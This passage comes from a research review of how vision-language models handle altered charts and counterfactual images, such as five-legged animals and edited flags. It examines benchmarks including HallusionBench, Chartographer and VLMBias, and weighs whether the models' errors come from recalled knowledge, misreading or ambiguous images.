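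The finished system reached 98.57% on the originals and 82.38% on the altered figures. Its hit rate was therefore about 82% and its false-alarm rate about 1%, so it could tell the two versions apart. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, however, Opus 4.6 saw a processed picture instead of the original. Software isolated the two discs by colour, flipped one half of the picture and laid it over the other. If the discs differed in size, a ring appeared around the smaller one, and the model only had to notice the ring. For most of the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures, Zha and colleagues left the image as it was and changed the prompt. One prompt named the illusion and told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". This instruction makes false alarms less likely, but a model that follows it will also call small, real differences equal.

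## Do models read an altered chart or repeat what they already know?

China won 51 gold medals at the 2008 Olympics, more than any other country. Suppose someone edits the medal table so that China has 23 and the United States leads with 36, and a VLM still answers that China came first. The model may have learned the result from any article about the Games, or it may have seen this particular table in training, perhaps with the same question and answer.

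Knowing a fact about the world can cause a model to misread any chart on that subject, even a new one. Remembering a published chart affects only the model's answers about that chart, but it can make a benchmark score meaningless, because the model could do well on published charts without being able to read new ones.

Both problems concern charts with altered data, whereas misleading charts keep the data and distort the presentation, for example by turning the vertical axis upside down so that a rise looks like a fall. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found that inverted axes changed the answers of all ten models tested. Stored knowledge can help with misleading charts. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 77% of 22 questions about real misleading charts, and 50% without seeing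 any chart.

### Charts that contradict known facts

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) included altered charts in an early test, *HallusionBench*. It has 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 images, 181 of which people edited by hand. Charts, tables and maps account for 457 of the questions. Models answered many of these questions without an image, with the original image and with an edited one. One question was whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and the edited map had the two states swapped.

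Asking without an image shows what a model already knows, which a sanity check on the original map can't do.

The main score, question-pair accuracy, extends paired accuracy to more than two versions. A question counts as correct only if the model gets every version right, including any version without an image. Without an image, "I don't know" is also accepted, since the benchmark isn't meant to test general knowledge.

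GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image model in 2023, scored 31.4%. The open-weight LLaVA-1.5 scored 9.5%, below the 15.6% reported for random answers. These scores also cover the benchmark's optical illusions, geometry problems and video frames, which were harder for the models than the charts. On all edited images together, GPT-4V was right 38.4% of the time, slightly below the 39.1% reported for random answers. That baseline is strangely low for yes/no questions, so it is hard to say whether GPT-4V did worse than chance.

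Some published examples look like recall. Without an image, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that New Mexico is smaller than Texas. When shown the edited map, they gave the same answer and claimed it was based on the map.

The medal table result is less clear. Without the table, GPT-4V correctly answered that China had won 51 gold medals. With the edited table, it still put China first but gave it 36, the number listed for the United States, and gave the United States 19, the number listed for Great Britain. It had evidently taken numbers from the table and assigned them to the wrong countries. Prior knowledge that China came first may have influenced how it matched them, but repeating the count from memory would have produced 51.

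Guan and colleagues swapped the values for China and the United States in a chart of countries by land area, which moved China from third place to fourth. GPT-4V correctly answered that China was fourth, but answered third when they rotated the chart. They classify this as a visual error because the model had read the upright version correctly. But third is also the answer it would give from memory, so it may have fallen back on what it knew once the chart became harder to read. People who saw a five-legged animal for only a fifth of a second also seem to have relied on what they already knew.

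Some questions also leave it unclear whether the model should answer from the chart or from memory. One asks whether China is the most populous country, with India second and the United States third, but the accompanying chart puts the United Kingdom first. The question is about the world and doesn't mention the chart, so a sensible person might answer from memory. Both models wrongly said the chart showed their answer, but a model that answered "yes, although this chart is wrong" would also have failed.

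Guan and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. They blamed stored knowledge when a model answered correctly without the image or with the original, then gave the same answer for the edited version. By this rule, stored knowledge caused 22% of GPT-4V's failures across the whole benchmark, misreading caused 46%, and the other 32% were mixed or uncertain. The rule can't reliably separate the two causes, because when an edit changes the right answer from yes to no, a model that misreads the edited chart and answers yes has also repeated its earlier answer.

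Models can also get these charts wrong when nothing in them contradicts prior knowledge. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) includes examples from the same benchmark in which a LLaVA model and a Qwen model, given the medal table with China in the lead, both rejected the correct ranking. In another example, the LLaVA model answered that Texas is not larger than California on a map that shows it is. If the maps and tables had been edited to make "no" the right answer, these models would have been right by accident. Question-pair accuracy guards against this by also requiring the right answer for the original image.

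### A familiar test with new numbers

Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, redrew the 12 charts in a well-known test of how well people read charts. The test dates from 2017 and uses real data, so a model could know the answers as facts or from having seen the test. The researchers replaced the data with mostly random values and made sure that every correct answer differed from the published one. They then gave GPT-4 and an early version of Gemini 53 questions, asking each question 120 times with the answer options in varying order.

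GPT-4 did better than random guessing on only 25 of the 53 questions, and Gemini on 24. Some scores were far below chance. On a four-option question about which Asian country had the fastest internet, GPT-4 was never right and Gemini was right 1% of the time, while 98% of people in the original test answered correctly. A model can score that far below the 25% expected from guessing only if it strongly favours a wrong answer, and the real-world answer is an obvious candidate.

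But the models also scored zero on questions where general knowledge wouldn't help. Neither model ever found the height of the person who stood out most in a scatterplot of 85 men. Gemini was always wrong about which of two ranges of taxi ratings was more common, although guessing would be right half the time. The models might have remembered these answers from the published test, but consistently misreading the charts could also produce these scores.

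Hong and colleagues also asked the questions without the charts. They had expected the models to do better with a chart, but their statistical tests didn't support this. They conclude that the models relied heavily on existing knowledge. But a model that can't read a chart wouldn't benefit from it either, and these models read charts poorly. In a pilot experiment, the models never extracted exact values from simple bar charts without printed numbers. When charts had printed labels, the models went by the labels even if they didn't match the bars.

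Charts about unfamiliar subjects would help separate poor reading from recall. *EncQA* (2025) takes this approach, with questions designed so that neither general knowledge nor the printed text alone is enough to answer them. A model that reads those charts well but fails on the redrawn internet speeds would be a much clearer case of recall.

### Changing the data behind a published chart

*Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test better suited to detecting memory of a particular chart. It takes 440 questions from three published collections: 150 from ChartQA about charts from the web, 148 from CharXiv about figures from scientific papers, and 142 from ChartMuseum about charts that are often more unusual in design, including maps, timelines and infographics.

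For each chart, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote down the data and wrote a program to redraw the chart from it. It then compared the redrawn chart with the original and revised the program up to five times. Human reviewers checked difficult cases and rejected charts that the program couldn't reproduce well enough. Of the 335 charts, 321 remained.

GPT-5.2 also wrote a second program that generated ten new datasets for each chart. The new data could change which bar was tallest or when a line peaked, but the chart type and general design stayed the same. The question also stayed the same unless the new data made it unanswerable. A third program calculated the right answer from the data, so nobody had to label 4,400 altered cases by hand.

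Redrawing a chart can make it easier or harder to read, so the researchers also tested each rebuilt chart with its original data. If a model does well on the original chart and on this version but badly when the data is changed, the redrawing can't be the main reason for the errors.

They tested nine proprietary and six open-weight models. A language model judged whether each answer matched the correct answer, and two other judges made nearly the same decisions on ChartMuseum.

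| Charts | Models | Original | Rebuilt, same data | New data | Relative change from original to new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% | −3.3% |
| ChartQA | Open-weight | 83.1% | 82.7% | 78.4% | −5.9% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% | +3.8% |
| CharXiv | Open-weight | 35.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% | −3.1% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% | −20.6% |
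| ChartMuseum | Open-weight | 27.5% | 26.7% | 23.5% | −14.5% |

Accuracy fell slightly on ChartQA, and on CharXiv no model's accuracy changed by a statistically reliable amount. On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models lost about a fifth of their original accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 55.4%, although it scored 71.8% on the rebuilt charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative loss, from 73.2% to 52.9%.

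The CharXiv result looks a little too good because the rebuilt charts were easier to read than the originals. Jiang and colleagues think the higher resolution helped. When they shrank rebuilt ChartMuseum charts to half their width and height, five OpenAI models lost the small advantage they had on them. Across all 15 models, average accuracy on CharXiv rose by 1.1% with the original charts as the baseline but fell by 6.1% with the rebuilt ones.

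New data can make a question harder, and the rebuilt charts can't reveal when this happens because they keep the old data. One question asks when metals prices peaked. In the original the answer was May 2024, but in one altered version the peak fell in December, which had no label on the axis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered November, the nearest label. They had found roughly the right place on the line but failed to work out the unlabeled month, a step the original chart didn't require. In an audit, the researchers judged 138 of the 142 rebuilt ChartMuseum questions to be about as hard as the originals, but it covered the charts with the old data.

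### Correct, noisy and stale answers

An average can hide what happens to individual questions, since a model may lose some that it had solved and gain others. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly on the original chart. They sorted its answers to the ten altered versions into three categories:

- **Correct update:** the model answers the altered chart correctly.
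- **Noisy update:** the model gives a wrong answer that differs from its original one.
- **Stale prediction:** the model repeats its original answer, which is now wrong.

| Charts | Models | Correct update | Noisy update | Stale prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA | Open-weight | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
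| CharXiv | Open-weight | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum | Open-weight | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

The stale rate works much like the bias rate, except that the expected answer comes from the model's earlier response instead of common knowledge.

On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models failed on 42.1% of the altered charts after solving the original. Fewer than a quarter of those failures were stale, meaning that the model repeated the original answer. The rest were noisy updates, wrong answers that differed from the original, so recitation of a memorised answer can't explain them. With the five-legged animals, by contrast, nearly every wrong answer was the usual number of legs.

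One CharXiv question asks which of several lines is furthest from a marked axis. In one altered version, the correct answer stayed the same, so a model could have got it right by repeating its original answer. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered the original correctly, but all three switched to the same wrong line.

Two flaws in the categories could make the models look less dependent on memory than they are, though neither seems likely to reverse the overall pattern. First, a repeated answer counts as a correct update if the new data leave the right answer unchanged, even though the model may not have updated anything. Second, the researchers compared the exact wording of old and new answers after some clean-up, so a model that recalled a value but phrased it slightly differently could end up in the noisy category.

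In all three collections, nearly half of the failures might have happened without any change to the data. When a model had correctly answered a question about an original ChartMuseum chart, it got the question wrong 22% of the time after the chart was rebuilt with the *same* data, pooled over all 15 models. With new data, the average failure rate was 49%. The corresponding figures are 17% and 38% for CharXiv, and 5% and 10% for ChartQA. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky, and a second attempt at a hard question will often go wrong.

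On ChartMuseum, proprietary models updated their answers correctly 78.7% of the time when they could answer from text printed on the chart, but only 46.0% of the time when the question depended on the shapes themselves, such as the lengths of bands. In one text-based example, which involved simple arithmetic with printed seat numbers, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all correctly changed their answer from 47 to 72. The gap between the two rates suggests that much of the difficulty is in reading the marks, although clear text could also make it easier for a model to override something it remembers.

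### Why a repeated answer is not proof of memorisation

A model can give the old answer because it misread the new chart. In one CharXiv figure, the question is how many steps of a staircase-shaped line separate two points. The correct answer was 4 in the original chart and 6 in the altered one. On the altered chart, GPT-5.4 answered 10, GPT-5.4 mini answered 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4. Only Gemini's answer counts as stale, because it matches the original chart, but Gemini could have miscounted as the other two did and reached 4 by chance.

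The clearest example of apparent recall comes from a chart of how people spend their time at different ages. Coloured bands show when each activity starts and stops, and the question is which "time waster" lasts longest. For the original chart, the answer was watching TV. After the data changed, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still gave that answer, and GPT-5.4 explained it in almost the same words as before.

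Sonnet's explanation did change in one respect, putting the start of the TV band at age 1 or 2 in the original chart and at 3 or 4 in the altered one. This looks more like a new, inaccurate reading than a recited one. The difference between the charts is easy to miss because the bands have no marked endpoints and the overall shapes are similar. Watching TV is also a plausible guess for someone who has never seen the chart, so the model may have relied on general knowledge.

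To test for recall more systematically, Jiang and colleagues compared these three models' explanations for the original and altered ChartMuseum charts. The 504 comparisons covered all the stale predictions and an equal number of noisy updates. GPT-4.1 mini rated how much each explanation for an altered chart reused specific claims from the explanation for the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. It was not told whether the answer was a stale prediction or a noisy update. GPT-5.4's explanations averaged 89.1 for stale predictions and 59.2 for noisy updates, and the other two models showed similar gaps.

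That difference is weaker evidence than it seems. Two explanations that both conclude "watching TV lasts longest" will share more claims than two with different conclusions, whether or not the model remembers anything. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons can't separate memorisation from random variation, harder charts, misreading or faulty reasoning. They ran five OpenAI models on ChartMuseum twice more, looking at questions where a model had solved the original but failed the altered version. Only 67% of these showed the same pattern in both new runs.

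Jiang and colleagues gave the models a chart every time, but asking the original questions without one would be a more direct check. If a model correctly named the longest band much more often for the original charts than for newly invented charts of the same kind, without seeing either, it would probably have learned the published answers.

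## What else could cause the wrong answers?

When a VLM answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, the obvious explanation is that it relied on learned knowledge of how many legs dogs have. It could also have failed to detect a badly drawn leg, or interpreted the question as being about dogs in general. Researchers can test these explanations because they predict somewhat different errors, but some are much harder to rule out than others.

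| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The image is unnatural or has traces of an image generator | Errors on any generated picture, whatever the question | Make the originals the same way, draw images with code, or use photographs of real exceptions |
| The changed part is too small or crowded | Fewer errors on larger or sharper pictures | Vary the resolution or crop the picture |
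| The model counts badly in general | Wrong answers above and below the right number, even for plain shapes | Use matched controls |
| The picture is ambiguous | Disagreement between people | Ask people who don't know the intended answer |
| The model takes the question to be about the kind of animal | Right answers once the wording clearly refers to the picture | Reword the question |
| The model notices the oddity but treats it as a mistake in the picture | The right number once the model knows the oddity is real | Tell the model, or let it comment |
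| The prompt mentions the usual answer | Fewer errors with a neutral prompt | Ask with and without the statement |
| The testers kept images on which models fail | Fewer errors on images chosen without running a model | Choose images by human judgement alone |

### Strange pictures and traces of image generators

An extra leg changes a dog's outline, and an image generator may also leave blurred edges or faint patterns that photographs don't have. A vision encoder that was trained mostly on ordinary pictures might process such an image badly, regardless of what the model has learned about dogs.

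Strangeness alone doesn't make VLMs fail. The models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested named the visible colour of recoloured objects more than 80% of the time, and a blue strawberry is about as unnatural as a five-legged dog. But recolouring leaves the shape intact, so a useful control for the dog would be a question about something the edit didn't change, such as which way the dog is facing. If models answered that correctly but miscounted the legs, the strangeness of the picture would be a poor explanation for the error.

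Vo and colleagues looked at the narrower question of whether a model reacts differently to pictures from its own company's generator. They used Google's Gemini-2.0 Flash to make the animal pictures and OpenAI's GPT-4o to make logos. On the logos, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the usual number in 89% of its answers, compared with 98% for Gemini-2.5 Pro and 97% for Sonnet-3.7. On the animals, Gemini-2.5 Pro and Sonnet-3.7 both gave the usual number every time. The researchers conclude that the generator doesn't explain the wrong answers, but the comparison only shows that it makes little difference whether the generator and the model come from the same company. Pictures from both generators could have flaws that lead every model to answer wrongly.

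The flags and game boards are better evidence because the researchers drew them with code. The bias rates were still 89% and 93%, so models can make this mistake even when the images contain no image-generator artifacts.

Traces of image editing could still add to the errors on animals. In VLMBias, the ordinary animals came from the same generator as the counterfactual ones, and Wang and colleagues regenerated their ordinary pictures with the model that made the edited ones. But in both cases only the counterfactual pictures went through a further step that changed the number of legs, so any traces of that step always appear with an unusual number of legs. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the editing tool redraw one of a dog's four legs without adding another.

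Photographs of real exceptions would avoid the problem. Many dogs live with three legs after an amputation, for example, and a photograph of one is a natural image with an unusual count. Neither Vo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used such photographs, though Wang and colleagues had people reject pictures with visible editing boundaries or breaks in texture. That removes the worst cases, but rating how natural each picture looks would be more informative, because researchers could then check whether models make more errors on the less natural ones.

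A picture can also be unfamiliar for reasons that have little to do with its subject. Wang and colleagues asked which way an object was facing and edited some pictures so that it faced up or down. Qwen3-VL 32B answered correctly for 93.3% of the ordinary pictures and 45.9% of the edited ones. When the researchers replaced each picture with a short caption, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella," the model chose the direction the picture would have shown in 42.1% of the ordinary cases and 2.7% of the edited ones. Random guessing among the six options would give 16.7%.

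This is a fairly direct measure of what the model treats as typical, but it doesn't show why the model failed on the edited pictures. All of the edited objects, and none of the ordinary ones, faced up or down. The model may be biased towards answering "sideways" for girls with umbrellas, or it may be bad at recognising "up" and "down" for any object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate these two explanations. Including objects that normally point upwards, such as rockets, would help.

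### Details that are too small to see

If models answer wrongly because the changed part is too small to make out, larger pictures should help. Vo and colleagues tested every picture at three sizes, and average accuracy rose only from 15.4% at 384 pixels to 18.3% at 1,152. o4-mini gained 5.9 percentage points, and Gemini-2.5 Pro gained almost nothing. The researchers take this as a sign that missing detail doesn't cause the errors.

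That conclusion seems too strong. Enlarging the picture doesn't change the share of the image that the leg takes up, and some systems shrink large images before the model processes them. When Zhang and colleagues instead increased the number of image tokens inside Qwen3.8-27B, the model counted the wolf's five legs correctly every time.

Another approach is to crop or magnify the part in question. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tried this on PriVE-Bench, a benchmark with altered object parts, counts, logos, everyday objects and brain scans. Crops and magnified panels helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For several open-weight models, the average effect was weak or negative.

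The improvement suggests that the two commercial models had trouble finding or making out the altered part, but cropping also removes some of the surroundings that identify the subject, which could explain the improvement too. A badge without the car around it is easier to read, and it may also be less likely to trigger the answer "four rings".

Vo and colleagues report a case in which cropping reduced the bias without improving the count. LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open-weight model, answered 4 for 99.4% of five-legged mammals. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the lower half, which contains the legs, that share fell to 78.3%. But accuracy on a mixture of four-legged and five-legged animals also fell, from 49.7% to 42.0%, as the model replaced many of its usual answers with other wrong ones.

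### Weak counting

A model that counts badly should also miscount things that have no usual number. Qwen3-VL 32B counted plain circles well but got nearly all the altered leg counts wrong, so poor counting is a weak explanation for its errors.

Gemma-4 31B counted the circles correctly only 54.4% of the time, far less often than Qwen, but it counted the legs correctly on about five times as many of the altered animals. If the ability to count simple shapes were the main limit, Qwen should have done better than Gemma on the legs.

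Weak counting is a more serious possibility for smaller models. Vo and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision-S on pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which don't suggest a usual number. It was right about 66% of the time, better than its 49.7% on the animals but still poor, since guessing between four and five would give 50%.

Both controls use separate flat shapes, which are easier to count than legs. A closer match would show five posts placed where the dog's legs are, partly covering one another. Until someone tests models on such pictures, it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the prior and how much from the difficulty of telling the legs apart.

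### Pictures that people could read differently

The extra limb in a generated picture might look like a tail, a shadow or the leg of another animal behind the first. If so, people should also disagree about how many limbs the animal has.

Nearly everyone who had two seconds to look at the animal images in VLMBias gave the intended number, so ambiguity in the images can explain only a small part of the models' errors on them.

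Wang and colleagues used a stricter check. They kept a picture only if two annotators who didn't know the intended answer both chose it and approved the picture's quality. The annotators accepted 110 of the 302 edited leg pictures, compared with 120 of the 135 recoloured animals. The altered animals that Qwen and Gemma mostly got wrong had all passed this check.

Nearly two thirds of the edited leg pictures were rejected because they had an unclear number of legs, the wrong number or some other flaw. A less careful benchmark that kept such pictures would count some defensible answers as errors. Ambiguity is less well tested outside the animal pictures. The viewing-time study didn't cover logos, flags or boards, and people may disagree, for example, about whether two thin stripes on a shoe are really one.

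### Answers to a different question

"This animal" can mean either the individual in the picture or its species. In a children's book, the caption "This animal has four legs" could be correct under a picture of a dog that has lost one. If a model interprets "How many legs does this animal have?" as a question about the species, "four" is a correct answer to that question.

The yes/no question in VLMBias, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", is even easier to read as a question about the species. A model could count all five legs on an altered puma and still answer yes, because pumas are a four-legged species. The low accuracy on that question is therefore weaker evidence than the counting results.

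If the models were mistaking the question for one about the species, clearer wording should help a great deal, but it barely does. The commercial models did almost as badly when told to "count the legs". Vo and colleagues also told the models not to rely on prior knowledge and to use only what was visible, which raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 18.9%. On the animals, they asked the models to locate each leg and count them one by one, which is hard to understand as a question about the species, and accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

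Two other results count against this explanation. The patterned grids don't show a species or other familiar kind that the question could be about, but the models still often gave the expected number. And when Golovanevsky and colleagues asked what colour most strawberries are, models often gave the colour of the one in the picture, which is the opposite mistake. The strawberry result comes from smaller models answering a different sort of question, so the comparison is only suggestive.

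A model might also detect the fifth leg and treat it as a mistake in the picture. Image generators have often drawn people with extra fingers, so it could be reasonable to report the number that the picture was presumably meant to show. VLMBias requires the answer as a number in curly brackets, which leaves little room to explain this.

A model might count five legs but dismiss one as a drawing error. To test o4-mini, Vo and colleagues showed it two example animals, one with four legs and one with five, and said that someone had verified the numbers. The model still gave the usual number for 78% of the test animals and the correct number for 2.6%. The researchers then added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of usual answers fell to 13%, but accuracy rose only to 8.3%. The other 79% of the answers were different wrong numbers. If o4-mini had counted five legs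 and dismissed one, the hint should have led it to answer 5.

By contrast, the same hint raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.8% to 60.8%, as we would expect if the model had detected the extra leg but hadn't reported it. Guessing could also explain the increase, because the hint rules out the usual number of legs and one of the examples had five. A model that answered 5 for every animal would be correct for 68 of the 91, or 75%, without using the images. To rule out guessing, the test needed animals with several different unusual numbers of legs.

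o4-mini also sometimes questioned the labels on the example pictures. It may have seen five legs and distrusted the picture, or it may have seen four and distrusted the label. Asking for a number and then for anything unusual in the picture would help to tell these apart. In VLind-Bench, Lee and colleagues check whether a model accepts an odd fact when they state it in writing, but a model that accepts a written statement may still treat the same oddity in a picture as an error.

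### Prompts that mention the usual answer

A prompt can suggest the usual answer. When Wang and colleagues placed sentences such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before their questions, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on ordinary and edited animals combined fell from 33.0% to 28.9%. But even without these sentences, the model was wrong about nearly all the edited animals.

The main prompts in PriVE-Bench state the usual fact before the question about the picture. A model that gives the usual answer may therefore be relying on its own knowledge or following the prompt, so error rates from these prompts aren't directly comparable with those from neutral questions.

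A formatting example in the prompt can contain the usual answer. Wang and colleagues asked for a number in curly brackets and gave 4 as the example, which is also the usual number of legs for a mammal. Seven of their ten models scored exactly 30.0% on the leg questions. Such different models would be unlikely to tie if they were counting, so they probably followed some simple rule, such as giving the usual number for the species or repeating the 4. The published scores don't show which rule. Vo and colleagues used 9 as their example, and their models still nearly always gave the usual number of legs, so a badly chosen example can't be the main cause of the wrong answers.

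### Images chosen because models fail on them

Testers can raise the error rate by keeping the pictures that models get wrong, as Luo and colleagues did when they removed items that were too easy. Vo and colleagues say they drew on failures they had seen in models when designing VLMBias, so its results aren't a general failure rate either. Using one model to filter the items also makes a benchmark harder for that model than for its competitors.

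Wang and colleagues selected their edited pictures by human agreement, and the models still failed on the legs. They later enlarged the set to about 400 leg pictures by adding only edited ones. Qwen3-VL 32B's overall accuracy fell from 33.0% to 23.5%, mainly because ordinary pictures now made up a smaller share. Accuracy would have fallen to about 19% if the new pictures had been exactly as hard as the old edited ones, so the first edited pictures were probably not unusually hard, or at least not by much.

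However, their animals came from VLMBias, which had already chosen to test leg counting. Having people select the pictures can't correct for choosing a task that researchers already knew models do badly on. To correct for that, testers would need to draw subjects and properties at random from a long list and keep every usable result.

### What a high bias rate adds

Any explanation in the table could produce low accuracy. On PriVE-Bench, GPT-5 was right about 46.7% of the counterfactual images and only 78.3% of the originals, where the usual answer is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46.6% and 70.7%. If whatever caused the errors on the originals affects both versions equally, about 22 of GPT-5's 53 percentage points of error on the counterfactual images don't come from a conflict between knowledge and image. Sun, Tu and colleagues therefore score usual answers separately from other errors.

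The bias rate helps narrow down the cause because a model that guesses or misreads the image should give a range of wrong numbers. If its wrong answers for a five-legged dog were spread evenly over 3, 4, 6 and 7, only a quarter of them would be 4, the usual number. In VLMBias, 94% of all answers about the animals gave the usual number.

If a picture shows a four-legged animal with an extra leg, a model may answer 4 because that is the usual number or because it overlooked a leg. Pictures with a missing part are better evidence that a model is relying on the usual number, because overlooking a part would make its answer too low. A miscount would give the usual number only if the model counted something that isn't there.

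VLMBias includes flags with a missing star or stripe and flags with an extra one. Its 40 different flag pictures were made from 20 flags, which suggests that each flag was altered once in each way. If so, the overall bias rate of 89% means that models gave the usual number for at least 78% of the flags with a missing star or stripe, even if they did so for every flag with an extra one. Overlooked details can't explain those answers, so the models must have got the usual number either from memory or by continuing the regular pattern on the flag.

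### Why the usual number can be a sensible guess

A high bias rate doesn't show that a model detected the right number but gave the usual one instead. When the visual evidence is unclear, the usual number is often the best guess, so even a model that combined that evidence perfectly with its prior knowledge could get every counterfactual image wrong.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two. Let *x* be the visual evidence that the model has extracted from the picture. Then

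$$\frac{P(5 \mid x)}{P(4 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid 5)}{P(x \mid 4)} \times \frac{P(5)}{P(4)}.$$

The left side is how much likelier five legs are than four once the model has the evidence. The first factor on the right is the strength of the evidence, and the second is the prior odds, meaning how common five-legged dogs are compared with four-legged ones before the model looks. Suppose the evidence favours five legs by 20 to 1, but there are 10,000 four-legged dogs for every five-legged one. The second number is only an illustration and not an estimate. The result is

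$$20 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{500},$$

so four legs are still 500 times likelier than five.

For example, suppose a model is shown 10,001 pictures of dogs, only one of which has five legs. That dog looks five-legged to the model, but so do 5% of the four-legged dogs, by mistake. A five-legged dog is therefore 20 times as likely as a four-legged one to look five-legged. But 500 of the 501 dogs that look five-legged have four legs, so the model should answer 4 every time.

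On a counterfactual test, this model would have a bias rate of 100%. It would also get a perfect score on the sanity check, because its answer is always right for ordinary dogs. Its scores would match those of a model that used no visual information about the legs, even though this model could detect the difference well.

Evidence of 20 to 1 is realistic. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of a small model's vision encoder. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals about 95% of the time, which corresponds to odds of roughly 20 to 1 if it was equally accurate for both.

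Whether "four" is a reasonable answer depends on the picture and its source. If a blurred night photograph of a fox from a wildlife camera seems to show a fifth leg, the extra leg is almost certainly a shadow or a branch. "Four" is then the more useful answer for someone who wants to know about the fox.

A clear picture, however, gives much stronger evidence than 20 to 1. People also know that dogs have four legs, but in the viewing-time study they gave the usual number much less often when they had longer to look. This fits the formula well, because more time gave them stronger evidence without changing what they knew about animals. If a model extracts only weak evidence from the same clear picture, its guess may be sensible given that evidence, but it has still failed to read the picture.

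Five-legged dogs are also far more common in counterfactual tests than in the world. In the animal part of VLMBias, every picture in the main test shows an animal with an extra leg. Even in a test with equal numbers of ordinary and altered dogs, the prior odds would be 1 to 1, and evidence of 20 to 1 would make five legs about 95% likely, whereas at real-world odds the same evidence would still leave four legs more likely. A model that receives one picture at a time usually has no information about how common altered pictures are in the test, so its errors may partly come from applying the real-world base rate.

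But the question is also evidence about the picture, because people rarely ask how many legs an ordinary dog has. If they were 1,000 times as likely to ask when the dog in the picture has an extra leg (another invented number), the prior odds of 10,000 to 1 against five legs would fall to 10 to 1. Evidence of 20 to 1 for five legs would then make five legs twice as likely as four. A model that relies on how common five-legged dogs are in the world, without adjusting for why someone is asking, gives the prior too much weight.

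The hint that the number of legs is unusual nearly removes the prior for 4. Given the hint, o4-mini mostly switched to other wrong numbers, so it can't have had strong evidence for five over the remaining numbers. In at least some of the cases where it had answered 4 without the hint, it seems to have been unable to count the legs.

A broader test would mix pictures of ordinary and altered dogs and tell the model what share are altered, raising that share with each run. As the share rises, a model that can see the extra leg should start to answer 5 for the altered dogs and stay right about most of the ordinary ones, while a model that can't see it would start to answer 5 for both. GPT-5 seemed to do the latter with discs, switching to "different" for both equal and unequal ones.

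## Which changes to the input or the training restore the right answer?

Suppose a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, but answers five when the prompt is changed. If the change couldn't have given the model any new visual ability, the model must already have been able to count the legs. Something other than an inability to count them must then explain its first answer, such as a strong expectation that dogs have four legs.

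This reasoning works only if the change doesn't make the visual task easier or the right answer easier to guess. Enlarging the legs would make them easier to count, and telling the model that the number is unusual would help it guess. A change that has no effect doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the change may have been too weak.

A lower bias rate isn't enough to show that a change restores the right answer either. If a model said 3 wherever it had given the biased answer 4, its bias rate would fall to zero, but those answers would still be wrong.

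### Removing the background

Removing the background helped most of the changes that Vo and colleagues tried on all of VLMBias. They used segmentation software to cut the relevant object out of each photograph. For the flags, boards and other drawings, they used code to remove the background or make it look very different. Then they asked the same questions again.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias rate | Other errors |
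|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 16.0% → 40.7% | 76.8% → 40.0% | 7.2% → 19.3% |
| Sonnet-3.7 | 16.6% → 42.5% | 76.6% → 39.7% | 6.8% → 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% → 39.7% | 76.6% → 32.7% | 9.5% → 27.6% |
| o3 | 18.5% → 35.3% | 74.8% → 34.6% | 6.7% → 30.1% |
| o4-mini | 20.3% → 32.5% | 73.7% → 28.5% | 6.1% → 39.0% |
| Average | 17.05% → 38.14% | 75.70% → 35.12% | 7.25% → 26.74% |

Removing the background lowered the bias rate by about 41 points, but only about half of the biased answers it eliminated became correct, and the rest became other errors. For o4-mini, the bias rate fell by 45 points but accuracy rose by only 12, so the model mostly made different mistakes.

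The researchers conclude that the background leads the models to give the usual answer. But removing the car, like cropping, also makes the badge easier to read, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could already count the rings in the full photograph.

A better test would replace the background with one that is equally busy but doesn't suggest the subject. For example, the researchers could paste the five-ring Audi badge onto a wooden fence at the same size. If accuracy rose as much as it did without any background, the car itself probably caused the errors.

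### Asking the model to look more carefully

A plain instruction meets both conditions much better, because it adds no visual detail and needn't hint at the answer. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Vo and colleagues also let the models answer and then asked them to double-check. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 19.75%, with gains ranging from 0.4 points for o4-mini to 4.3 for Sonnet-3.7. Gains this small are weak evidence about whether the models have an unused ability, though a large gain would have been good evidence that they do. On illusions, a similar instruction changed many of GPT-5's answers but mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

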